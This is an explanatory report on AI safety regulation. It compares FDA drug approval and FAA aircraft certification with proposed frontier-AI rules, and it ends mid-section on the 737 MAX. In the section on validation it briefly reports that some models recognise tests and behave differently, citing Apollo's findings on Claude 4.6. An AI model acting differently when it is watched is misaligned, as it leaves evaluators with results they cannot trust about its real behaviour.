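# Why no regulator makes AI developers prove safety before release, and what could

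## What does a safety gatekeeper do that other rules do not?

AI safety research, which studies how to make AI less likely to cause harm, has produced tests, training techniques and safeguards, and researchers report that some of them work. The companies that build the most capable AI models largely decide for themselves whether to use them. In the United States, a drug maker must satisfy a regulator before it sells a new medicine, and an aircraft maker must do so before its new airliner carries passengers, but no federal law requires the same of an AI developer. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a survey by the lawyer Jonathan Tam from late November 2026, found that federal safeguards were mostly voluntary, that several bills in Congress to impose mandatory ones had not become law, and that a few states had firmer requirements.

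The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, repair a computer program and answer a medical question, whereas older systems each did one job. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually go by the amount of computation used in training. California's threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The companies that train such models are called frontier developers, and California places its heavier duties only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

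### Why a working method can go unused

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with contributions from more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries. It divides the field into four parts. Risk assessment measures what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon. Development covers how the model is built, including steps such as filtering weapons-related text out of the training data. Control means watching a running system and stepping in when it misbehaves. Societal resilience prepares the rest of society, for example by patching vulnerable software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Below, "safety method" means any technique or procedure from this work that should make a model less likely to cause harm.

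Bengio and colleagues state that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This is expert judgement, since their executive summary gives no count of such incidents. For sexual abuse images and "nudification" (using AI to undress people in photographs), for example, they describe the science as comparatively mature and name standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. Incidents of this kind nonetheless rose sharply over the past year, partly because some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards. Poor adoption is only part of the cause, because much of the abuse uses models that anyone can download and strip of their protections.

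Expense and delay explain much of the reluctance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this problem for a laboratory that lets hostile outsiders try to overturn its safety claims. The laboratory has to fund the documentation and checking and accept the delay. Its rivals avoid all of this and move faster, which brings them funding, staff and customers. The paper is about research claims, but the same incentive applies to any safeguard that slows a release or makes a product less useful.

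Some developers accept such costs anyway, though unevenly. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies on their safety frameworks, the written policies that set out which dangers a developer tests for and how it will respond. The grades ran from B- to F. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The institute campaigns on AI risk and its grades are opinions. Still, companies are under little compulsion to keep commitments they can drop when keeping them becomes expensive.

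### What "validated" has to mean

Requiring a method that does not work would make little sense. A method counts as validated here if tests that others can repeat show its benefit and those tests predict what happens in real use.

Suppose a developer builds a filter that blocks requests for help with explosives, and it stops 99 of 100 test requests. A second laboratory runs the same test and also gets 99, so the result is repeatable. But if real users rephrase their requests and half of them get through, the test has failed to predict how well the filter works in practice, and a regulator who required the filter because of that test would have improved safety very little.

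AI testing often fails at this second step. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They found that benchmarks are less useful for judging products in actual use than they should be. The main difficulties were that human raters disagree about what counts as unsafe, and that benchmark developers have no clear way to ensure that results hold outside the test. Five interviews are a small sample, but Bengio and colleagues describe the same problems across the field. They also report that some models can now tell when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests models independently of their developers, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that Apollo could not treat its own results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment,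 meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend.

Checks on real-world outcomes are also rare. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI practices under an international scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. The number of safety methods that would count as validated today is therefore open to dispute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls for more research into how well safeguards work in practice.

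### Five things a rule can demand

Governments have several ways to make a company take safety more seriously than it otherwise would. From weakest to strongest, a rule can require a company to:

1. Publish information. A restaurant chain prints calorie counts on its menu and goes on selling whatever it likes.
2. Follow its own written plan. A food factory writes down how it will keep contamination out, and an inspector checks that the staff do what the plan says.
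3. Accept independent evaluation. A public company lets an outside accountant audit its books.
4. Wait for permission. A homeowner cannot start building an extension until the local authority grants a permit.
5. Meet a standard, or use a method, that someone else has set. A landlord has to fit smoke alarms whether or not he thinks them worth the money.

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or file information. If customers, investors and journalists do nothing with that information, the company can carry on as before.

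The written plan goes further because it commits the company to something. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* examined such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection and concluded that they can be effective. The rules are flexible, which is useful because a firm usually knows its own plant better than any official does, but the firm also decides how demanding its plan will be. An independent evaluator has less to gain from a generous assessment, although a bad report does not stop a release unless another rule attaches consequences to it.

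A permit requirement takes the final decision away from the company. An outside standard limits the company's choice about how to be safe, to a degree that depends on how the standard is written. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, a 2020 paper, distinguishes means-based regulation, which specifies the technology a firm must use, from performance regulation, which specifies only the result. For example, a means-based rule might require every car to have anti-lock brakes, while a performance rule might require every car to stop within a set distance.

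The ranking is rough, because a smoke-alarm law that nobody enforces may well change less than a hygiene score in a restaurant window. Rules also come in combinations, which is one reason calls for an "FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration that approves American medicines, can be unclear. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, a set of tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. A legislature could grant any one of these without the others.

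Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define gatekeeping more strictly. In what they call approval regulation, the regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Many rules have only one of these two elements. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make release depend on those results.

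### Approval and blocking power

Premarket approval keeps a product off the market until a regulator says yes. If a government has only the power to block dangerous products, the maker may release a product without approval, though the government may step in to stop it.

| | Premarket approval | Blocking power |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The maker, by applying | The government, by intervening |
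| Who bears the burden of proof? | The maker, to show acceptable safety | The government, to show unacceptable danger |
| What if nobody acts? | The product stays off the market | The product goes on sale |

American law once required proof of safety before sale for some products containing ephedrine but not for others. Ephedrine is a stimulant found in the herb ephedra, and doctors have long used it against asthma. According to Porter (2007), in *Dietary Supplements*, a briefing for Congress, makers of ephedrine medicines came under drug law and had to prove safety and effectiveness in controlled studies. Makers of ephedra pills for weight loss and body-building did not, because a 1994 act had exempted dietary supplements from approval. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, in any proceeding to have a supplement declared unsafe, "the United States shall bear the burden of proof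 on each element", and the judge decides every issue afresh instead of deferring to the agency.

The FDA received several hundred reports of harm from ephedra during the 1990s, including some deaths. In June 1997 it proposed a cap on the dose and compulsory warnings. Critics objected that voluntary reports could not show that ephedra had caused the injuries, and the agency withdrew the proposed dose limit in April 2000, when it had about 1,200 reports. Ephedra stayed on sale until the FDA banned it in February 2004, after the deaths of several athletes and more than six years after the first proposal. A federal court overturned the ban in 2005, but an appeals court reversed that decision in August 2006.

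The delay came from missing data as well as official caution. As Porter points out, nobody had been required to test the supplements before sale, so the FDA had no reliable baseline of side effects to compare the reports with. The law required the government to prove its case, while excusing the only people who could easily have gathered the evidence from doing so.

Still, the FDA's burden of proof was lighter than it may sound. In its final rule, published in the Federal Register in 2004, the agency maintained that it did not have to prove harm to particular people, only that the known and likely risks outweighed the benefits. Requiring approval also has drawbacks. Congress wrote the supplement law partly to keep unreasonable barriers from holding up safe products, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2014) records growth from 4,000 products in 1994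 to about 55,000 in 2009. A regulator that had to approve each one would have needed many more staff. There are far fewer frontier models, so workload is a weaker objection to requiring approval for them.

An AI bill can give the government power to block a model without requiring developers to get a license before release. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge to halt it, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. If the department did nothing, the release would go ahead. The department would still start from a better position than the FDA did with ephedra, because the draft also requires developers to test their models and admit outside evaluators.

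### Forcing evidence and forcing methods

People who want a gatekeeper for AI often expect it to make developers both produce safety evidence and adopt a particular safety method. Safety evidence means test results and analysis that show whether a product's risks are acceptable. A rule can require either without the other. A landlord who fits a smoke alarm has adopted a safety method but hasn't produced evidence about whether the building is safe. A drug company produces a great deal of evidence about its medicine, but no official tells it which molecule to develop.

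Approval is strongest at making firms produce evidence, for reasons Carpenter and Ezell explain. A regulator is likely to set a higher bar for launch than the firm would, so the firm runs more tests than it would have chosen to. The firm also follows the regulator's preferred testing practices, because results from other methods may not win approval. A firm with more products on the way has another reason to behave well, since it will soon need approval again. This reasoning rests on formal models and the history of medicines, and no one has yet observed these effects in a frontier developer.

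A rule can also require companies to submit safety evidence without requiring them to get approval. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements* describes such a rule for supplements with new ingredients. With some exceptions, the company must send the agency its safety information at least 75 days before sale, but it does not need the agency's agreement to proceed.

Approval affects methods less directly. If a regulator would not permit a model's release until the developer showed that it gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer might filter its training data, train the model to refuse such requests, or put a second system in front of it to catch them. It would choose the cheapest method that satisfied the regulator, which might not be the method that researchers think best. A rule requiring developers to filter training data would settle the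 choice of method, but if filtering later proved weak, every developer could comply in full while the danger remained. The AI Now Institute fears that approval itself could similarly turn into "check-box certification".

Both kinds of rule therefore depend on validation. A regulator can sensibly require a safety method only if the method works. If it requires evidence, it needs tests that predict real behaviour, or developers will bring it clean results from tests that their models had recognised as tests. Two questions therefore apply to company frameworks, the EU AI Act, the state laws, White House practice, liability and the bills before Congress. Does the arrangement make a developer produce safety evidence that it would not otherwise have produced? Does it make the developer use a safety method that it would not otherwise have used?

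## How does the FDA make drug companies prove safety and benefit?

Until 1938, a company could sell a new drug in the United States without testing it, and the government could act only afterwards, on narrow grounds, much as it later could with ephedra. Congress moved the burden of proof to drug makers in two steps, in 1938 and 1962.

### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early treatment for bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not toxicity, before the company shipped it across the country. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.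 A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, but no law required them.

FDA staff recovered most of the 240 gallons, and they could legally seize the drug only because of its name. "Elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it did not, so the agency could charge the company with misbranding. Ballentine notes that if the label had read "solution", the company would have broken no law.

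The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. However, as the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. The system therefore combined premarket approval with blocking power, since a drug went on sale if officials did nothing.

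Thalidomide tested that system. A German company introduced the drug as a sedative in 1956, and it was soon sold in more than 40 countries. In September 1960 Merrell, an American company, applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because Merrell had little clinical evidence and almost none on the effects of long-term use. She kept refusing despite heavy pressure from the company. By late 1961 foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies, and there were eventually thousands of cases worldwide.

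The United States had 17 known cases of thalidomide birth defects because Merrell had given out the drug without waiting for approval. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) says that 1,200 American doctors received it without the agency's knowledge. The 1938 act controlled sales but left companies largely free to hand out unapproved drugs as experiments.

The 1962 amendments closed both gaps. A drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had failed to object in time, and a company had to submit its plans and animal results to the agency before testing a drug on people. The amendments also made companies prove that a drug worked, a requirement that had little to do with thalidomide. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and extravagant advertising since 1959. His price controls failed in Congress, but his bill passed with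 the effectiveness requirement.

The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess drugs it had cleared on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and eventually judged about a third of them ineffective. One was Lutrexin, made by a company called Hynson. According to a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court judgment, the FDA had told Hynson that its studies were too poorly controlled to support its claims, but let the application take effect because the 1938 act allowed the agency to judge only safety.

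### How the FDA defined a good trial

In 1962, Congress asked for "adequate and well-controlled" investigations by qualified experts, but few people then knew how to run them. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official quoted by Quality Digest, recalled that early trials were full of problems, which the agency's staff studied and worked to correct.

In May 1970 the FDA issued regulations that set out the scientific requirements for an adequate trial. The drug industry's trade association sued to stop them, and Latchum (1970), in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*, ruled for the government. Later in the decade the agency wrote 25 guidelines on designing trials for different classes of drug, according to the FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations*. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's standards developed alongside pharmacology, and that cancer researchers, especially at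 the National Cancer Institute, shaped its approach to testing in phases.

The current rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, says that a trial should separate the effect of the drug from everything else that might make a patient better. Most colds clear up within a week or two, for example, so a company could give cold sufferers a useless pill and truthfully report that nearly all of them recovered. A good trial guards against this in several ways:

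- A control group takes a placebo (a dummy pill), an existing treatment or nothing, to show what would have happened without the drug.
- Researchers assign patients to the groups at random, so that the healthier ones do not all end up taking the drug.
- Where possible, neither patients nor researchers know who is taking what, because hope can influence both symptoms and the way people record them.
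- The company decides before the trial which outcome will count and how it will analyze the results. Otherwise it could measure 20 things and report the one that looked good.

Even a well-run trial can give the wrong answer by chance. Under the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has about a one-in-40 chance of appearing to work. Suppose companies run final trials of 100 drugs, ten of which work, and each trial detects a working drug nine times out of ten. About nine working drugs will pass, but so will about two of the 90 useless ones, so about one in five of the drugs that pass will be useless. If every drug has to pass a second, independent trial, about eight working drugs will get through and almost certainly none of the useless ones.

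This is one reason the FDA traditionally expected two such trials. The law also lets it accept one trial together with other confirmatory evidence, and the agency now proposes to use that option more widely, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Under the FDA's draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the extra evidence could include trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The agency might set a stricter statistical standard for a drug with little earlier evidence. The draft is not binding. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *It’s Official* expected "more evolution than revolution", with the FDA still asking for further trials in some cases.

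### One drug's path to the pharmacy

A company with a new pill for high blood pressure, for example, must first show through laboratory and animal studies that testing it on people would be reasonably safe. It then sends the FDA the results, along with the pill's composition and manufacturing method. As *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* explains, the company must wait 30 days before starting a trial so that officials can review the file. The trial may begin if the FDA does not object within that time and an ethics committee approves the plan. Volunteers generally have to give informed consent.

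Trials usually run in three phases. The trial sizes below come from the FDA's public guide *Step 3: Clinical Research*. The success rates come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), a study by two research firms and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's trade association.

| Stage | Typical size | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go on to the next stage |
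|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Find side effects and a tolerable dose | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Measure benefits and harms against a control group | 58% |
| FDA review | No new patients | Decide whether the evidence is good enough | 91% |

About eight of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 trials reach the market. Some of the rest prove dangerous or ineffective, and companies abandon others for business reasons.

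The company talks to the FDA throughout. The agency wants to discuss the evidence for effectiveness no later than the end of phase 2, before the company commits to its largest trials. For the blood pressure pill, the two would settle questions like how long patients should take it and which existing drug, if any, it should be tested against.

After phase 3, the company submits an application with its trial results, manufacturing data and proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Under its performance goals for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, it then aims to decide on 90 percent of applications for new kinds of drug within ten months, or within six for drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatments. Companies pay fees that help fund this work, which the AI Now Institute worries gives the industry leverage over its regulator.

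Since every drug has side effects, the FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients described on the label. A cancer drug that causes severe nausea may be approved, while a cold remedy with the same effect probably would not be. If the agency is satisfied, it approves the drug for stated uses. If not, it sends the company a letter listing the problems, and the company can correct them, run another trial or give up.

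The FDA can refuse to approve a new drug without showing that it is harmful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it can refuse if the company has provided too little information to determine whether the drug is safe. Missing information therefore keeps a new drug off the market, whereas it had allowed ephedra to stay on sale.

After approval, the company must report serious side effects, and the FDA may require further studies, inspect factories, change the label or withdraw the drug. These powers are less effective than the power to refuse approval, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), because the agency finds it harder to act once a product is on the market and has a weaker record of success when it does.

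### Why companies pay for the trials

A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to test it rigorously, because a good result may increase sales somewhat but a bad one could end them. Before approval, the company has no sales to lose and can get them only with a good result. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from the trials rather than the agency's decision. Companies drop most of the drugs they can't support with evidence before the last stage, so the high approval rate at that stage doesn't show that the FDA's veto has little effect.

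The AI Now Institute sees the FDA as producing information as well as guarding against dangerous products. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies must give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, which its staff examine themselves, sometimes reaching different conclusions from the company's. A 2007 law requires the agency to publish the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs, and requires companies to release some of their own data. Doctors and rivals developing similar drugs can therefore learn from trials that a company ran mainly to satisfy the regulator.

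Other institutions reinforce the FDA's decisions. Insurers can refuse to pay for a drug, and doctors can decline to prescribe it, even after the agency approves it. Injured patients can sue, and their lawyers may uncover further documents.

The history gives this account some support. According to the FDA, many companies set up rigorous programs of controlled trials for the first time after 1962, and the agency's review of older drugs suggests that companies had not been doing enough to find out whether their products worked. The FDA made the claim about trials while celebrating its own law, and medical research was becoming more rigorous anyway, so nobody can say exactly how much of the change was due to regulation. But the Lutrexin case shows the difference the legal standard could make. FDA staff had found the same weakness in Hynson's studies before 1962, when they had no power to keep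 the drug off the market because of it.

Paying for the evidence also gives companies influence over it. The legal scholar Rodwin observes that a company chooses the researchers who test its drug, and that they depend on it for income and report to it instead of to the FDA. He discusses a reform that would bar drug companies from designing or running these trials. Currently, the FDA relies on its rules for trial design and its own review of the data to limit the bias.

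### When a trial measures the wrong thing

Patients take a blood pressure pill to avoid strokes and heart attacks, but a trial that counted those might need thousands of people and several years. Measuring blood pressure is much quicker. A measurement used in place of the outcome that matters is called a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure is a good one because many trials have shown that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes.

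Heart rhythm proved to be a bad stand-in for survival. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed those beats. The FDA approved both in the mid-1980s based on that effect. Many doctors assumed the drugs would also save lives and prescribed them to heart attack survivors whose irregular heartbeats caused few or no symptoms.

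The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a trial to test that assumption. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats. The researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the beats. Only patients whose beats it suppressed entered the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. So for everyone who received encainide or flecainide in the main trial, the drug had already "worked" by the surrogate measure.

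Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs (8.3 percent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 percent). Most of the excess deaths came from disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to control. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial in 1989 because of the deaths.

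Extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. A surrogate can be an accurate sign of risk and still be a poor test of treatment, because a drug may improve the measurement while doing harm in another way. The same problem can arise when a developer trains an AI model to score well on a safety benchmark.

The FDA still accepts surrogates, since waiting years to count deaths or strokes would delay useful medicines. In its 2026 draft guidance, the agency prefers direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive, and it asks companies that use a surrogate to provide evidence linking a drug's effect on the surrogate to an effect on patients. A surrogate backed by strong evidence can support ordinary approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support accelerated approval, a faster route for serious diseases.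 After accelerated approval, the company normally has to run further trials to confirm that patients benefit.

CAST also shows that a regulator with a veto can make companies produce evidence, but only about what the regulator has agreed to measure. The makers of encainide and flecainide had given the FDA the evidence it asked for, and once they could sell the drugs, they had little commercial reason to find out whether patients lived longer. Taxpayers funded CAST, which answered that question.

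### A proven treatment can still go unused

Approval allows a company to sell a drug, but no doctor has to prescribe it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from heart attack survivors, the same kind of patients as those in CAST. Beta blockers slow the heart and reduce its workload. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, published in 1982, randomly assigned 3,837 survivors to the beta blocker propranolol or a placebo. Over about two years, 7.2 percent of those on the drug died, compared with 9.8 percent of those on the placebo.

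Doctors were nevertheless slow to prescribe beta blockers. Soumerai, McLaughlin and colleagues (1997), in *Adverse Outcomes of Underuse of β-Blockers in Elderly Survivors of Acute Myocardial Infarction*, found that only 21 percent of eligible older patients in New Jersey received one between 1987 and 1992. These patients were older than most people in the 1982 trial, which may have made some doctors cautious. In the same period, some doctors were giving heart attack survivors rhythm drugs that nobody had shown to save lives, while many others were not prescribing beta blockers, which did save lives.

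Delays like this are common. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed research on how long medical findings take to reach patients. Several studies found an average of about 17 years, but the review warned against treating that figure as precise, because the studies measured the delay between different start and end points. Some of the delay may be sensible, since a doctor who waits for a second trial will sometimes avoid a treatment that turns out to be harmful.

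Use of beta blockers eventually rose, with help from outside the FDA. In 1996 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a private body that accredits American health insurers, began reporting how many of each insurer's heart attack patients received them. Thomas Lee's *Eulogy for a Quality Measure* (2007) reports that the share then rose from less than two-thirds to more than nine-tenths, and that the committee retired the measure because so little room for improvement remained. Medical societies were also urging doctors to prescribe the drugs at the time, so publishing the figures may explain only part of the increase.

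## How does aviation certification make manufacturers use proven safety methods?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order every airline in the United States to install a safety device, whereas no federal official can order a doctor to prescribe beta blockers. The FAA also checks how engineers designed an aircraft, while the FDA has little interest in how a company came up with a drug. The FAA therefore influences safety methods much more directly than the FDA does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed an AI agency modeled on the FAA.

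### Three certificates

An airliner needs three approvals before it can carry passengers:

- The type certificate approves the design. The manufacturer uses calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show that the design meets the FAA's airworthiness standards, which cover everything from the strength of the wings to emergency exits.
- The production certificate approves the factory. The manufacturer has to show that its quality checks will keep every copy true to the approved design.
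- The airworthiness certificate approves one particular plane. It confirms that the plane matches the design and is in a condition to fly safely.

A plane with a safe design can still be dangerous if it is built badly. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the plane about two months earlier, according to the US Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2024). Accident investigators found that factory workers had removed the bolts that held the panel in place and never put them back.

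### One in a billion flight hours

Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations covers most of an airliner's systems, including its electrics, hydraulics and flight controls. Manufacturers must work out what could fail and how serious the effects would be. The more serious the effects, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, gives these limits:

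| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

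The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours and estimated that system failures caused a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 different system failures that could destroy it. They divided the risk equally among these failures, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

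If a manufacturer sells 1,000 airliners and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 90 million hours. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour then has about a 9 percent chance of ever happening in that fleet. But if the design had 100 such possible failures, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about nine crashes. The FAA does not treat its figures as targets for the accident rate or accept a good calculation as sufficient proof of safety. It separately requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or matter only in extremely rare conditions.

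Manufacturers can't verify a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying the plane. To be 95 percent confident, they would need about three billion hours without the failure, which would take the fleet of 1,000 planes 1,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, a system that depends on it alone exceeds the catastrophic limit by a factor of 10,000. If the plane has two independent sensors and can fly safely with either, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is well within the limit.

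That calculation assumes somebody notices when one sensor breaks. Suppose the second sensor is a backup that mechanics check only every 1,000 hours. A fault in it will go unnoticed for 500 hours on average, so at any given moment the backup has about a one-in-200 chance of already being broken. The risk of losing both sensors rises to about one in 20 million per hour, 50 times the limit.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the rule, acknowledged that the old version could let through a plane with a hidden failure of this kind. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, limit the risk from the rest, and make the necessary inspections mandatory for airlines.

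### Why software is different

Mechanical parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails because of mistakes in its design or code, and every copy contains the same mistakes. If two flight computers run the same faulty program, both can fail at the same moment, so the second offers no protection against those mistakes.

Testing cannot find every mistake either. A program with just 40 on-off inputs has about a trillion input combinations, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 35 years. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts what it calls development assurance, which means controlling how engineers specify, write and check the software. The controls are more rigorous where a failure would do more harm.

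The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the private standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 69 if the effect would be hazardous, 62 if major and 26 if minor. Software that cannot affect safety has none. The more severe the possible failure, the more checks someone other than the author has to carry out.

Engineers must be able to trace each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The tests must be more demanding when a mistake could do more harm. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. If a mistake would have a major effect, the tests must run the line of code that checks these conditions at least once. If it could be catastrophic, they must also show that changing either condition alone changes the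 result.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from DO-178C's 71 objectives. Confidence in the standard comes from engineering judgment and decades of experience with airliners. No one has run a trial comparing planes built with and without it, so its benefit is less rigorously validated than that of a drug like propranolol. The standard also does more to check that a program meets its requirements than to check that the requirements are wise. Frontier models pose a harder problem because developers train them instead of writing their behavior line by line.

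### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

The law requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, but DO-178C is not itself a law. FAA guidance describes "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that failures meet this requirement. A method a regulator accepts for this purpose is called a means of compliance.

A manufacturer may propose a different method, but it has to persuade the FAA that the method is good enough. If the agency disagrees late in the project, the manufacturer may have to redo years of work while its customers wait. Using a method the FAA already recognizes avoids much of that risk. Manufacturers also write the same standards into supplier contracts, so a company that makes flight computers may have little choice but to follow DO-178C.

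This arrangement lets specialists write the technical details and leaves room for better methods. When existing rules do not cover a novel feature, the FAA can also write "special conditions" for that particular design.

The formal rules change slowly. An advisory group to the FAA recommended consistent limits on hidden failures in May 2010. European regulators adopted them in January 2020 and the FAA in August 2024. The FAA's rule also addressed a 1999 recommendation from accident investigators for more reliable rudder systems. The delay did less damage than it might have, because manufacturers were already doing some of the inspections voluntarily and the FAA was using special conditions to fill gaps. Similar delays could matter more for AI, because developers replace their leading models within months, whereas airliners stay in service for decades.

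### Ordering airlines to fix their planes

The FDA finds it hard to act against a drug that is already on sale, but the FAA routinely orders changes to planes in service. Its main tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. For example, the FAA might order airlines to replace a pump within six months or inspect a wing every 1,000 flights. An airline that misses the deadline cannot legally fly the plane. The FAA issues hundreds of these directives a year.

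The FAA can also require a safety device across many types of aircraft. In December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The plane was working normally, but the pilots had descended too low. Engineers had already developed an alarm that used radio waves to measure a plane's height above the ground and sounded if that height was shrinking dangerously fast. The FAA ordered airlines to install it on large airliners within about a year. Crashes of working planes into the ground then became much less common among US airlines, although air traffic controllers also gained a low-altitude warning system in the same period.

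The alarm measured only the plane's height above the ground directly below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, seconds after the alarm sounded, and 159 people died. By then engineers were developing a version that compared the plane's position with a digital map of the terrain and could warn pilots up to a minute ahead. Government researchers studied earlier crashes and concluded that the new version could have prevented nearly all of them. In 2000 the FAA required alarms that use terrain maps and gave airlines until 2005 to upgrade existing planes.

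Flying into terrain used to be one of the main causes of airline deaths and is now rare. The alarm is only partly responsible, because satellite navigation and better training also helped. It also can't prevent a crash if the crew ignores it, as the pilots of an Airbus did before they hit hills near Islamabad in 2010. But once the FAA judged that the alarm worked, it set a deadline for every airline to have it.

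### How the 737 MAX passed

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and two of the planes crashed within the next two years, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces how this happened.

The MAX was an updated version of a plane first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing type certificate instead of seeking a new one. The plane's larger engines affected its handling, and Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. In certain conditions, MCAS pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air.

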